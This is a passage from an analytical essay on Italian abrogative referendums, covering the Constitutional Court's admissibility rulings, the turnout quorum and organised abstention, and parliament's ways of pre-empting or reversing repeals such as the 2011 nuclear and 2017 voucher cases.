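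The Court has also limited how far promoters may change a law's meaning by cutting words. In *Sentenza n. 26* (2017), it refused a CGIL question on unfair dismissal. Workers' right to reinstatement depended on the size of the firm, with a threshold of 15 employees for most employers and five for farms. The deletions would have applied the farm threshold to all employers. The Court thought this amounted to proposing a new rule.

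In 2020 regional councils wanted to fill every seat in parliament from single-member districts. That required a new map, so their referendum proposal also cut words from a law that had authorised the government to redraw districts for a different purpose. The Court found this "excessively manipulative". As Blando summarises the judgment, a repeal may not produce a text radically different from the original and wider in scope.

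Both rules are hard to satisfy together when a question concerns an electoral law. The promoters of the 2020 question had to supply an electoral map so that the system could be used immediately, and the Court rejected the question because of how they supplied it.

How far promoters may cut a law's text is also hard to predict. The citizenship question that the Court admitted in 2025 would have extended a five-year period meant for adopted adults to foreigners in general, much as the 2017 question would have extended a threshold meant for farms to all employers. The Court saw the five-year period as consistent with the rest of the citizenship law. This difference is real but small, and promoters could hardly have foreseen that it would be enough to get the question admitted.

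### Killing with consent and cannabis

Article 579 of the Italian criminal code sets a prison term of six to fifteen years for killing a person with their consent. In 2021 campaigners for legal euthanasia gathered signatures for a referendum to delete the penalty and a few other words. The remaining text would have punished such a killing only if the victim was a minor or mentally impaired, or if someone had obtained the consent by force or deceit, and it would have treated those cases as ordinary murder.

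The promoters wanted to build on a 2019 judgment that allowed assisted suicide under certain conditions. Parliament had not passed a law on the subject, and patients too disabled to take a lethal drug themselves could not benefit from the judgment.

In judgment 50 of 2022, the Court rejected a referendum question on the killing of a consenting person. Its text did not mention illness, so it would have made it lawful to kill any adult who had validly consented. In its press release, *Inammissibile il quesito sull'omicidio del consenziente* (2022), the Court concluded that this would deprive life of the minimum protection the Constitution requires.

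The promoters had already replied to this concern. They argued that Italian courts accept consent only if it is serious, explicit and maintained until death, and that judges would treat a person driven by heartbreak or financial ruin as mentally impaired. They added that the Constitution does not require parliament to protect every right through criminal law, and that the Court could still review the new rules after the vote.

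The last argument is weaker than it looks, because criminal penalties do not apply retroactively, so a later judgment or a new law could not have made killings committed in the meantime punishable. The promoters' account of consent also depended on judges stretching the idea of mental impairment to cover ordinary despair. But the refusal is in tension with the Court's repeated statement that it does not judge the constitutionality of the resulting law at this stage, because the Court had to consider what the law would permit after a Yes vote and compare that with the Constitution.

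In judgment 51 of the same year, the Court refused a question meant to legalise growing cannabis and to end prison sentences for most cannabis offences. *Referendum a pezzi* (2022), from the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, gives the Court's reasons. Minor cases of the same acts would still have carried prison sentences, a heavier kind of penalty than serious cases would have carried. Growing cannabis would also have stayed punishable under other articles. The Court also thought the deletions would legalise hard drugs, a claim the promoters called absurd.

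The Court described the outcome as plainly at odds with the referendum's purpose. But it identifies that purpose from the question's wording and legal effects, and disregards what the promoters say they want. To find that the wording fails to achieve that purpose, judges must already have inferred the purpose from another source or from only part of the wording. Promoters therefore cannot be sure what purpose the Court will find.

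### Regional autonomy

Italy's Constitution lets regions ask for additional powers. A June 2024 law set out how they could get them, and opponents requested a referendum to repeal all of it. Five regional councils and more than 500,000 voters supported the request.

In judgment 192 of 2024, while the referendum request was pending, the Constitutional Court struck down much of the law. Regions could now receive only specific functions, not whole fields such as education. The Court also removed the rules for setting the minimum services that people must receive everywhere in Italy. Until parliament wrote new rules, regions could not take over functions that affected civil or social rights.

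The Central Office thought enough of the law remained for a vote and amended the question to mention the judgment. The Constitutional Court disagreed in judgment 10 of 2025. It held that voters could not tell what was left of the law or what repealing it would do, and would therefore treat the referendum as a vote for or against regional autonomy itself, which only a constitutional amendment can abolish.

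The promoters themselves gave this some support when they told the Court that regions could obtain additional powers under the Constitution without the 2024 law. Many people might have voted Yes to stop regional autonomy, even though repeal would only have removed the remaining rules for granting it.

Even so, the question was about as simple as a referendum question can be. Voters can want a law repealed without understanding every clause that survives in it. The obscurity also came from the Court's earlier judgment, so the law's opponents lost their chance to vote partly because the Court had agreed with many objections to it.

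### How often the Court refuses

The share of requests the Court refuses has varied widely between rounds. The Court admitted four of the five requests on assisted reproduction discussed in *Il "modello" della sentenza n. 16 del 1978* (Azzariti 2005). *Il giudizio di ammissibilità sui referendum del 2025* (Morrone 2025) counts one refusal among six requests. The table adds four other rounds.

| Round | Requests | Refused |
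|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 8 | 4 |
| 1991, electoral laws | 3 | 2 |
| 2005, assisted reproduction | 5 | 1 |
| 2012, electoral law | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 3 |
| 2025 | 6 | 1 |

The Court refused 13 of these 32 requests, or 41%. The requests come from some of the best-known and most disputed rounds, so the overall refusal rate since 1972 may well be different. The variation between rounds does not show a steady trend towards strictness or leniency, because each round contained different kinds of question.

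Whether the Court admits a request may depend more on the type of request than on the year. Morrone notes that the request the Court refused in 2025 was the only one that would have simply repealed a law, while the five it admitted would also have created new rules. In 2005, too, the Court refused the request for complete repeal and admitted the four for partial repeal. The Court's review may therefore encourage promoters to write the technical questions that voters find hardest to follow.

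Constitutional referendums do not go through the Constitutional Court's admissibility review. *Referendum sulla riforma costituzionale della magistratura* (Gatta, 2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 the Central Office accepted a request from 500,000 voters for such a referendum and reworded the question on the reform of the judiciary.

### Whether the Court has too much discretion

Critics accuse the Court of inventing a filter that is not in the Constitution. Caruso argues that Article 75 provides for a simple check on the type of law involved, and that the Court has moved away from this since 1978. Azzariti wrote of the "manifest uncertainty" of its case law. This unpredictability is especially harmful to promoters because they learn the result only after a national signature campaign. The Court also cannot split or rewrite a question, so one badly chosen clause can make the whole request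 inadmissible.

A further, political complaint is that promoters often turn to a referendum because parliament has failed to act, and the Court then holds the consequences of that failure against them. In 1978 it admitted that parliament was decades late in reforming the military courts but still refused the request. In the 2022 end-of-life case, parliament could have passed a law with the safeguards that a referendum was unable to add by deleting words.

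Defenders answer that a vote means little if people cannot tell what they are choosing. Brancati, in *Preservare il referendum abrogativo*, explains the single-subject rule as a way to keep the referendum a real choice. Di Capua, in *Corte costituzionale italiana e populismo*, credits the Court with preventing distorted uses of referendums, but also wants tighter and more predictable limits on what the Court does.

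The need for clear questions justifies refusing the one on 97 articles, which would have made voters accept or reject all the repeals together. It is a weaker justification for the 2025 refusal. The argument for protecting constitutional rights is stronger, because a repeal needs only a majority of those voting and a turnout of just over half, so a little more than a quarter of the electorate could remove a protection everyone relies on.

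Neither argument is a reason for the review to come so late. If the Court examined questions before the signature campaign, as it suggested in 1978, promoters could correct a faulty one and try again. The Court would have just as much discretion, but a rejection would set promoters back much less.

### Why Switzerland manages without such a review

In Switzerland no court reviews the question, and the vote goes ahead once the Federal Chancellery has confirmed the signatures.

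The Swiss can do without a review partly because challengers cannot choose the wording and a No leaves the previous law in place. If voters rejected a new electoral law, for example, the old one would stay in force. A No can stop parliament from extending a right, but it cannot take away a right that people have under existing law.

The Swiss procedure, however, does not protect voters from mixed subjects. In 2019 they had to accept or reject a corporate tax reform and extra money for the state pension together. Anyone who wanted only one of the two had the same problem as an Italian voter faced with 97 articles of the criminal code. Italy's single-subject rule binds the promoters of a referendum, while the Swiss parliament decides what to combine in a law.

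## Italy's turnout quorum and organised abstention

A question that passes the Constitutional Court's review can still fail because of the turnout quorum, which requires more than half of eligible voters to take part. The rule is usually defended as a way to stop a small, active group from striking down a law while most people are paying no attention. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, give two more arguments for such rules: a low-turnout result may lack legitimacy, and minorities need protection on matters that call for broad agreement.

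Blando quotes the lawyer Guarino, who pointed out in 1948 that the quorum lets a law's supporters defeat a referendum on it simply by not voting.

### How a No vote can help to repeal a law

Suppose 100 people are eligible to vote. Of these, 45 want to repeal a law, 25 want to keep it and 30 never vote. If the opponents of repeal all vote, turnout is 70 and repeal wins by 45 to 25. If they all stay at home, turnout is 45 and the vote is void, so the law remains in force.

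A single opponent can even cause the repeal to pass by voting. In this example, 45 people vote for repeal and the quorum is 51 voters. If five opponents vote, turnout is 50 and the vote is void. If a sixth also votes, the quorum is met and repeal passes by 45 to 6.

A boycott can change the result only when Yes voters make up between a quarter and half of the electorate. If more than half of the electorate votes Yes, repeal passes whatever the opponents do. If a quarter or less votes Yes, repeal fails even without a boycott, because turnout could exceed half only if No votes outnumbered Yes votes. Within the range, opponents are safer staying at home unless they expect to outnumber the Yes side.

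People who never vote make a boycott much easier. If 30 of 100 eligible voters never vote, the Yes side needs 51 of the remaining 70 (73%) to reach the quorum alone. If 40 never vote, it needs 51 of the remaining 60 (85%).

In June 1995 Italians voted on repealing a rule about deducting trade union dues. According to the Consiglio regionale del Piemonte, turnout was 57.1% and 56.2% voted Yes. No voters made up more than a fifth of the electorate, so if they had refused that ballot paper, turnout would have fallen below the quorum and the rule would have survived.

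Oregon had a similar quorum for local votes on property tax. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites a study of 1,117 of these measures, 141 of which failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough additional No voters had turned out to meet the quorum.

### Campaigning under a quorum

Herrera and Mattozzi also built a model of how a quorum changes campaigns. One side wants a reform and the other defends the existing law. Each decides how much to spend on getting its own supporters to vote, without knowing what the other will spend. Neither knows what share of people support the reform, and any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

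In the paper's numerical example, winning is worth 4 units to each side, and a side that spends x gets a fraction 1 − e^(−x) of its supporters to vote. Each extra unit of spending therefore brings out fewer people than the last. The table shows the results at different quorums.

| Quorum | Defenders spend | Reformers spend | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
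| None, or below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, each side gets half of its supporters to the polls. With a quorum of 25%, the defenders stop campaigning and hope that turnout will fall short of it. The reformers spend more, but not enough to replace the defenders' voters, so turnout falls from 50% to 31%. With a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is only 35%, which is too low to meet the quorum, although turnout would have been 50% without one. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the "quorum paradox".

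The model also shows that a quorum can let the minority win. With the 40% quorum, the reformers get about 70% of their supporters to vote, so they need the support of at least 57% of the population (0.40 ÷ 0.70). If support is between 50% and 57%, the reform fails even though most people want it. With the 25% quorum, the reformers get about 62% of their supporters to vote and need the support of only 40% of the population. If support is between 40% and 50%, the reform passes even though most people oppose it, because the opponents stay at home. A quorum can therefore make reform more likely. The defenders still prefer to stay at home because they save the cost of a campaign.

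The last row of the table is unrealistic, since Italians do campaign and vote under a 50% quorum. That row follows from the assumption that nobody votes unless a party mobilises them. Herrera and Mattozzi note that if some people always vote, both sides may campaign even with a quorum above half. The Italian votes they list fit the middle rows better. In four votes between 1990 and 2005, at least 88% of those who voted chose Yes, and turnout was below half in three.

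In *The Italian referendum*, Chessa and Fragnelli (2022) study the voting rule rather than campaigns. They compare a rule that allows only Yes or No votes with rules that also let people stay at home or cast a blank ballot. They examine how easily a proposal can pass, how much power people have to block it, and when one voter can change the result, all of which the quorum strongly affects.

For example, if five voters can each vote Yes, vote No or stay at home, there are 243 possible combinations. Repeal passes in 96 of them without a quorum, and in 81 if at least three people must take part.

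One of the five is deciding whether to vote No or stay at home. Each of the other four can vote Yes, vote No or stay at home, which gives 81 combinations. Without a quorum, her No vote defeats the repeal in 16 of these cases and never helps it. With the quorum, her No vote defeats the repeal in 12 cases but causes it to pass in 6, by bringing turnout up to the required level. A Yes vote changes the result in 19 cases without the quorum and in 24 with it. The quorum protects the existing law overall, but it makes a No vote less useful to opponents of the repeal and sometimes harmful to their aim. In Italy, a blank ballot can also help a repeal pass, because it counts towards turnout.

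The count unrealistically treats every combination as equally likely, but data on real votes also suggest that quorums keep people at home. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2008) covers all referendums from 1970 to 2007 in countries that now belong to the EU, and finds that a turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ from others in ways that also affect turnout, so a laboratory test is useful. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues put people in groups of nine and gave each a preference for change or for the status quo. Some participants gained from voting itself, which imitated a sense of civic duty. Even so, a turnout quorum led supporters of the status quo to abstain.

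### Repeal votes since 1974

The table lists every day on which Italians have voted in abrogative referendums. Figures up to 2016 are based on the official results of the Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali. Most figures are rounded because turnout sometimes differed slightly between questions on the same day.

| Year | Main subjects | Questions | Turnout (%) | Quorum met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
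| 1974 | Divorce | 1 | 88 | Yes |
| 1978 | Public order, party funding | 2 | 81 | Yes |
| 1981 | Abortion, life imprisonment | 5 | 79 | Yes |
| 1985 | Wage indexation | 1 | 78 | Yes |
| 1987 | Nuclear power, judges' liability | 5 | 65 | Yes |
| 1990 | Hunting, pesticides | 3 | 43 | No |
| 1991 | Preference votes | 1 | 62.5 | Yes |
| 1993 | Senate elections, party funding | 8 | 77 | Yes |
| 1995 | Television, trade unions, shops | 12 | 57 | Yes |
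| 1997 | Judiciary, journalists, hunting | 7 | 30 | No |
| 1999 | Chamber elections | 1 | 49.6 | No |
| 2000 | Elections, judiciary, dismissal | 7 | 32 | No |
| 2003 | Dismissal, power lines | 2 | 26 | No |
| 2005 | Assisted reproduction | 4 | 26 | No |
| 2009 | Electoral law | 3 | 23 | No |
| 2011 | Water, nuclear power, ministers' immunity | 4 | 55 | Yes |
| 2016 | Offshore drilling | 1 | 31 | No |
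| 2022 | Judiciary | 5 | 20 | No |
| 2025 | Labour law, citizenship | 5 | 30 | No |

Turnout reached the quorum on eight of the first nine voting days, but on only one of the ten since 1997. Opponents of repeal used to vote and often won. According to Blitz Quotidiano, 35 questions met the quorum up to 2009; Yes won 19 of them and No won 16. The No side has not won a valid vote since 1995.

In 1991 Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader and a former prime minister, advised Italians to stay away from the referendum on preference voting. His advice failed because the Yes voters alone were almost 60% of the electorate, before subtracting blank and spoiled ballots, and would have met the quorum even if every opponent had stayed at home. Casali (2025), in *Stay home, stay silent*, sees the 2025 calls for abstention as an echo of Craxi's.

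The 1999 vote came much closer to the quorum. Promoters wanted to end the proportional allocation that still applied to a quarter of the Chamber's seats, and 91.5% of voters agreed. But turnout was 49.6%, roughly 200,000 voters short. The Yes side had the support of a little over 40% of the electorate. If another 200,000 opponents had voted No, the repeal would have passed.

In 2005 Italy held a referendum on four proposals to repeal parts of a restrictive law on assisted reproduction. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, head of the Italian bishops' conference, called on Catholics to stay away. *The Economist*, quoted in an early draft by Herrera and Mattozzi, thought he feared defeat and wanted to use the abstention of people who didn't care. Some Catholic politicians, including the centre-left leader Romano Prodi, criticised the tactic. Only 26% of voters took part, and about 88% of them voted Yes.

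Yes voters were less than a quarter of the electorate, so if enough opponents had voted to meet the quorum, the No side would still have won. The Church's campaign is often cited as a successful boycott, but it could have changed the outcome only if it also discouraged Yes supporters by convincing them that the vote would be void, which is possible. Herrera and Mattozzi suggested that turnout might have exceeded 50% without a quorum, and proposed watching the constitutional referendum of June 2006, which had no quorum. Turnout was 53.8%, but one vote on a different subject is weak support for their suggestion.

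The last success came in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, when about 95% voted Yes to repeals concerning water services, nuclear power and a legal shield for ministers. Opponents urged people to go to the seaside instead of voting, but Yes voters alone made up about half of the electorate. Since 1997, promoters have therefore met the quorum only when they needed few, if any, opponents to vote.

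### June 2025

Four of the five questions in June 2025 concerned labour law, covering unfair dismissal, compensation in small firms, fixed-term contracts and accidents among contractors' workers. The trade union confederation CGIL had promoted these four, with support from most of the centre-left. One of them targeted the Jobs Act, a reform the Democratic Party itself had introduced ten years earlier. The fifth was the citizenship question.

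According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, 30.6% of voters in Italy and 23.8% of those abroad took part. Swissinfo's *Italy's referendum flop sends a warning to the left* puts the Yes vote on the four labour questions at between 86% and 88%.

The governing parties had urged people to abstain. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station but did not take the ballot papers, so she did not count towards turnout. Critics in the press, including La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, thought this might look disrespectful to the referendum's promoters.

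Istituto Cattaneo's *Referendum 2025* (2025) noted that past turnout and opinion polls had already made clear that the quorum could not be reached. The parties on the Yes side therefore treated the referendum as a test of how many voters they could mobilise against the government. By that measure they did fairly well. Il Regno (2025) compared the 12.25 million Yes votes on the dismissal question with the 12.3 million votes that had given the centre-right its majority in 2022.

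Turnout was highest in Tuscany (39.1%) and Emilia-Romagna (38.1%), where the left has long been strong, and lowest in Trentino-Alto Adige, Sicily and Calabria, at around 23%. It exceeded 50% in only 28 municipalities, and Il Sole 24 Ore reported that local elections on the same days had raised turnout in several of them. The regional pattern is consistent with a boycott by the right, but turnout is usually lower in southern regions whatever the parties advise.

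### Boycott or declining turnout?

Counting only voters in Italy, turnout in the June 2025 referendums was 19.4 points below 50%. Part of this shortfall reflects a general decline in voting. Turnout in general elections fell from 80.5% in 2008 to 63.9% in 2022.

The 2011 referendum can be used to estimate how much of the 2025 shortfall came from the general decline in turnout. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Istituto Cattaneo found that abstention in 2011 was 23.4 points higher than in the 2008 election. The same gap below turnout in the 2022 election would give 40.5%, so a referendum as popular as the one in 2011 would now miss the 50% quorum by about 9.5 points. If referendum turnout instead falls in proportion to election turnout, it would be about 45%, and the decline would explain only about 5 points of the 2025 shortfall.

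That leaves 10 to 15 points for deliberate abstention and lack of interest. Constitutional referendums help separate the two because they have no quorum, so opponents gain nothing by staying at home. Istituto Ixè's *Referendum Costituzionale 22-23 marzo 2026* (2026) gives their turnout as 34.1% in 2001, 53.8% in 2006, 68.5% in 2016, 53.8% in 2020 and 58.9% in 2026.

The vote closest in time to the June 2025 referendum was held in March 2026, on the government's reform of the judiciary. According to Muolo (2026), in *Referendum*, 53.3% voted No, which was the opposition's side. The government's side drew about 27% of the electorate, compared with only about 4% on the labour questions in June 2025, when its side was No. The opposition's side drew about 31% in 2026 and 27% in 2025. Compared with 2026, the 2025 vote was missing about 23 points of the electorate on the government's side and 5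 on the opposition's, so most of the missing voters were probably government supporters.

Deliberate abstention could account for at most 23 points, which would be enough to explain the whole shortfall. The true figure may be lower, because some centre-right voters may have liked the labour proposals or had no opinion on them, and because the government campaigned hard for its own reform in 2026. The comparison also suggests that the two sides would have been almost equal in an open contest in 2025, so the government might have won one, but abstention was safer.

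Lack of interest can also produce very low turnout without any boycott. In 2001, 34.1% voted in a constitutional referendum, a few months after about 81% had voted in the general election. Turnout also fell in repeal referendums before it fell in elections. It was 30% in the 1997 repeal votes, a year after 83% had voted in a general election.

Yet the subject alone doesn't explain low turnout. Italians voted on separating the careers of judges and prosecutors in 2000, 2022 and 2026. The first two were repeal votes with a quorum, and turnout was 32% and 20%. The third was a constitutional referendum with no quorum, and turnout was 58.9%. But the repeal questions were narrower and more technical. Martina Trettel of Eurac Research also points out that people may treat a constitutional referendum as a verdict on the government, which probably raises turnout.

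The 2020 figure is a poor benchmark because many places held local elections on the same days. *Concurrent elections and voting behaviour* (Armillei and Cavallotti, 2021) estimates that municipal elections raised referendum turnout by 24.3 percentage points where they took place, and regional elections by 13.8 points.

The general decline thus explains roughly a quarter to a half of the 2025 shortfall. Deliberate abstention may explain most of the rest, but the figures don't show how much was due to indifference. The general decline and deliberate abstention also reinforce each other. In the 1970s, when over 90% of Italians voted in general elections, the Yes side needed about 55% of regular voters to reach the quorum if all its opponents stayed home. At the 2022 turnout level, it needs 78%.

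### Officials who urge abstention

The most disputed call for abstention in 2025 came from Ignazio La Russa, the president of the Senate, who promised to "make propaganda for people to stay at home". Casali objects that the Constitution calls voting a civic duty, and that nobody can distinguish people who abstain in support of a law from those who have given up on politics. She adds that Article 98 of the electoral law penalises public officials who incite abstention.

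Blando thinks La Russa should have kept silent because of his office, but doubts that the criminal provision applies. He thinks La Russa was speaking as a party politician. The political scientist Giorgio Malet told Swissinfo that calling for abstention made strategic sense for the government's side.

It is hard to blame a party that opposes a repeal for urging abstention, because its supporters' No votes could help the referendum reach the quorum and pass. The objection is stronger when officials urge abstention, because people expect the president of a chamber to protect the voting process. But banning officials from doing so would do little to raise turnout, because party leaders and bishops could still give the same advice.

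### What voting reveals

A boycott also weakens the secrecy of the ballot. In 1999 more than nine in ten voters chose Yes, so anyone seen at the polling station had very probably voted Yes. In March 2026, by contrast, nobody could guess how a neighbour had voted from seeing her there.

When opponents abstain, turning out can reveal how someone voted, which could matter most in a small town or at work. An employee who voted in the 2025 referendum on the dismissal rules had probably voted to repeal the law her employer preferred. An opponent of repeal who stayed at home revealed much less, because most people stayed at home. It is unknown how many people this deters from voting, but the pressure falls mainly on the Yes side, which needs a high turnout to reach the quorum.

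### Alternatives to the quorum

After the 2025 vote, a constitutional bill in the Senato della Repubblica again raised the question of reform. Its explanatory text argues that turnout has been low whatever the subject, that the quorum has become impossible to reach, and that parliament should not ignore the views of millions of voters.

Trettel and the constitutional lawyer Augusto Barbera favour a quorum of half the turnout at the last general election. Another option is to require both a majority and a minimum number of Yes votes, for example 25% of the electorate. Italy could also abolish the quorum. The table applies these rules to three past votes, assuming the same people would have voted.

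| Rule | 1999 | 2005 | 2025, labour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present quorum | Void | Void | Void |
| Half of last election's turnout | Repeal passes (41% needed) | Void (41% needed) | Void, narrowly (32% needed) |
| Yes votes from 25% of the electorate | Repeal passes | Fails | Close to the limit |
| No quorum | Repeal passes | Repeal passes | Repeal passes |

If the quorum had been based on turnout at the last election, only one of the ten failed voting days, in 1999, would have met it. Such a quorum would stop people who never vote from counting against a repeal, but opponents could still defeat one by abstaining if Yes voters alone were too few to meet the lower quorum. The quorum would also fall with election turnout. Today it would be 32%, so a repeal could pass with the votes of little more than 16% of the electorate.

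The main fault of the present rule is that a No vote can help the Yes side by raising turnout to the quorum. Requiring a minimum share of the electorate to vote Yes would remove this fault. A repeal can now pass with Yes votes from just over a quarter of the electorate if almost as many people vote No, so a threshold of 25% would barely change the minimum Yes vote needed. Opponents might still stay at home if they expected the Yes side to miss the threshold. Herrera and Mattozzi think such a rule works much like a turnout quorum. But in an experiment by Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, who prefer it to a turnout quorum, it had almost no effect on whether opponents voted.

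They also tested a rule under which a proposal fails if enough people vote against it, even if more vote for it. This gives opponents a reason to turn out. In the example of 100 voters, a limit of 20 No votes would let the 25 opponents keep the law. The objection is that the rule openly lets a minority overrule a larger group, although a minority can already do this less visibly through a boycott.

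Abolishing the quorum would end the boycott, as in Switzerland and in Italy's constitutional referendums, which have no quorum. But at the 2022 turnout of about 20%, a tenth of the electorate could then have repealed a law. More people would probably vote if every vote counted, though the low turnout at the 2001 constitutional referendum suggests that they might not. If the aim is to protect existing laws, Herrera and Mattozzi suggest making referendums harder to call. Italy could drop the quorum and require more signatures, but that would favour large organisations over small groups.

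The model implies that any quorum Italy keeps should be far below the turnout the country wants. In the numerical example, turnout reaches half of the electorate only if the quorum is no higher than about 16%. If the quorum is higher, the law's defenders do better by staying at home.

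## What parliament can do before and after a repeal vote

After voters repeal a rule, parliament can legislate on the same subject the next day. It can also change the law before the vote. How much the veto achieves therefore depends on what parliament puts in place of the rejected rule. Parliament may pass the same rule again, which defeats the veto, or pass a similar one under another name. It may also write a new law that meets the voters' objection, which is presumably what those who use the veto hope for. Most disputes are about whether a particular law meets that objection or is a disguised copy of the old rule.

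### Postponing the vote

An early general election delays a referendum by at least a year. Under Italy's 1970 referendum statute, Law 352, calling the election suspends any vote already scheduled, and the timetable resumes 365 days after the election.

The opponents of divorce had their request ready for a vote in 1972, but the President dissolved parliament that February and Italians did not vote on it until May 1974. The early election of 1976 postponed a vote on abortion, and parliament ended that request in May 1978 by legalising abortion. A vote on the electoral law was due in 2008 but took place in June 2009. Parliament can also shorten the wait. In 1987 it passed a special law that allowed the votes on judges and nuclear power to take place five months after the June election.

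Many Italians suspected the parties of dissolving parliament in 1972 and 1976 partly to escape repeal votes. This is hard to prove, because the governing coalitions were in trouble for other reasons.

### When the question moves to a new text

Law 352 originally required the Court of Cassation's Central Office to stop a referendum if parliament repealed the targeted law before the vote. It made no exception for cases where parliament replaced that law with a similar one.

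The request to repeal the 1975 public order law made the gap obvious. In August 1977 parliament replaced Article 5 of that law, and the Central Office dropped the article from the question. But according to Baldazzi's *La tormentata vicenda della normativa in materia nucleare* (2012), the new article described almost the same offence and mainly increased the penalty.

In *Sentenza 68/1978*, the Corte costituzionale held that parliament keeps its power to legislate at every stage, even after the President has called a referendum, because new problems may arise in the meantime. It rejected the promoters' argument that parliament should be able to stop a vote only by repealing the law outright. But if a new law changes neither the guiding principles of the old one nor the essential content of its rules, the referendum must go ahead on the new text. Otherwise, the Court pointed out, parliament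 could cancel a vote by copying the old law into a new one.

The comparison depends on what the promoters want to repeal. If they target a whole law, the Central Office compares the principles of the old and new laws, and a change of principle cancels the vote even if some of the old rules remain. If they target particular provisions, it compares the essential content of the old and new provisions. The Central Office decides after hearing the promoters. If it transfers the question to the new text, the Constitutional Court must check whether that question is admissible.

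In June 1978 Italians voted on the public order law as amended. Two other votes planned for the same day lapsed because parliament had passed new laws in May on psychiatric hospitals and on the commission that investigated ministers. The psychiatric law stopped new admissions to the old asylums, so the promoters of that referendum got much of what they wanted without a vote.

### Concessions and evasions

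The test works badly when a question strikes out only a few words. In 1990 promoters wanted to give every employee the right to get their job back after an unfair dismissal, a right that Article 18 of the Workers' Statute gave only in workplaces with more than 15 employees. They proposed deleting the words "of Article 18 and" from Article 35, which set the threshold. Parliament deleted those words itself but wrote the same threshold into Article 18. It also gave workers in small firms weaker protection, which let the employer choose between rehiring them and paying compensation.

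The Central Office compared the dismissal rules as a whole before and after the change and ended the referendum. Baldazzi calls parliament's move fraudulent because the words had no meaning by themselves and the only reason to delete them was to extend reinstatement, which parliament had avoided doing. He is right that the promoters had asked for a different change, but parliament's version gave many workers a protection they had lacked, and a referendum might have given them nothing. The three questions that went to a vote that June failed to reach the quorum, as did a 2003 proposal to extend reinstatement.

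The Central Office was stricter in 1993, over a request to end the special programme of state aid to southern Italy. Parliament had declared the relevant provisions abolished but kept them in force until the end of the year. On 23 March the Central Office ruled that this was not enough. The government then issued a decree that transferred the work of the two aid agencies to other bodies and replaced the programme with ordinary aid to poor areas anywhere in Italy. The Central Office accepted this on 7 April, 11 days before the vote. The government made this larger concession under the threat that the referendum question would be moved to the new text.

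### Nuclear power in 2011

Between 2008 and 2010, Silvio Berlusconi's government prepared a return to nuclear power, which Italy had abandoned after the 1987 referendums. Opponents requested a repeal vote, and on 23 March 2011, less than two weeks after the Fukushima accident, the President called it for 12 and 13 June.

A decree of 31 March suspended the nuclear programme for a year. Parliament turned the decree into a permanent law on 26 May, removing the one-year limit and repealing or changing every provision named in the referendum question. But paragraph 1 of the relevant article gave the need for more scientific evidence on safety as the reason for not going ahead with nuclear plants. Paragraph 8 required the government to adopt a new energy strategy within 12 months, without ruling out nuclear power. Berlusconi and other members of the majority had said publicly that they meant to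 return to nuclear development after the referendums. The promoters told the Corte costituzionale that the repeal's only purpose was to prevent the vote.

In early June the Central Office found that the new law allowed a flexible energy policy that could include nuclear plants even in the near future. It rewrote the question to ask for the repeal of paragraphs 1 and 8. On 7 June, five days before the polls opened, the Corte costituzionale admitted the new version in *Sentenza 174/2011* (2011). Blitz Quotidiano quotes the court as saying that the question now had the clear purpose of excluding nuclear energy. Italians abroad had already voted by post on the old wording. Voters at home had less than a week to learn what they were being asked, although most probably understood the vote as one for or against nuclear power anyway.

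Baldazzi welcomes the decision because the Central Office compared the texts and also considered what the promoters were trying to achieve. He shows that its earlier decisions were inconsistent, with some ignoring the promoters' aim and others treating it as almost decisive. The usual objection to relying on the aim is that a request for repeal states no reasons. Some people may sign because they reject a law's principle, and others because they think the law doesn't take it far enough.

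### Work vouchers in 2017

The nuclear law failed to stop the vote because its text still showed the government's plan. In 2017 parliament repealed the challenged rules completely, then passed the replacement in a separate law.

Italian employers could pay for casual work with vouchers that cost 10 euros each. The worker received 7.50 euros, and most of the rest went to social insurance. Employers bought about 134 million vouchers in 2016. The trade union confederation CGIL argued that vouchers were replacing regular jobs and helping employers hide undeclared work. It collected signatures for a repeal vote, which the government set for 28 May 2017.

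On 17 March the government repealed the voucher rules by decree, which parliament confirmed in April. The decree also made the change proposed in another CGIL referendum question, on a company's liability for the wages of its contractors' workers. This left nothing to vote on, so the Central Office ended both referendums. On 21 June, less than four weeks after the date set for the cancelled vote, parliament passed a new scheme for casual work as part of a budget package.

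| | Vouchers, until March 2017 | New scheme, from July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Almost any employer | Households, and firms with up to five permanent employees |
| Most a worker could earn in a year | €7,000 | €5,000 |
| Most a worker could earn from one business | €2,000 | €2,500 |
| Worker's net pay per hour in a business | €7.50 | At least €9 |
| Payment | Vouchers bought in advance | Online account with the social insurance agency |

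The new scheme met part of the objection, since larger firms could no longer use it and workers earned more. But it again let users pay for casual work by the hour without an ordinary employment contract. The CGIL considered it a trick and held a national demonstration in Rome. From 2023 parliament opened the scheme to firms with up to ten permanent employees and doubled the amount each user could spend in a year to €10,000.

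If voters had repealed the vouchers in May, the June law might have been open to challenge as a re-enactment. Because no vote took place, parliament had no popular decision to respect. To force a vote on the new scheme, the CGIL would have had to collect another 500,000 signatures.

### What followed four successful repeals

Parliament has also brought back parts of rules that voters did repeal.

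| Vote | What voters repealed | What followed | Time after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | Limits on suing judges | A law that let people sue the state instead | 5 months |
| April 1993 | The Ministry of Agriculture | A ministry of agricultural, food and forestry resources | Under 8 months |
| April 1993 | Annual state funding of parties | Payments for election expenses, then funding through income tax | Under 8 months; almost 4 years |
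| June 2011 | Limits on councils running local services themselves | Nearly the same limits, except for water | 2 months |

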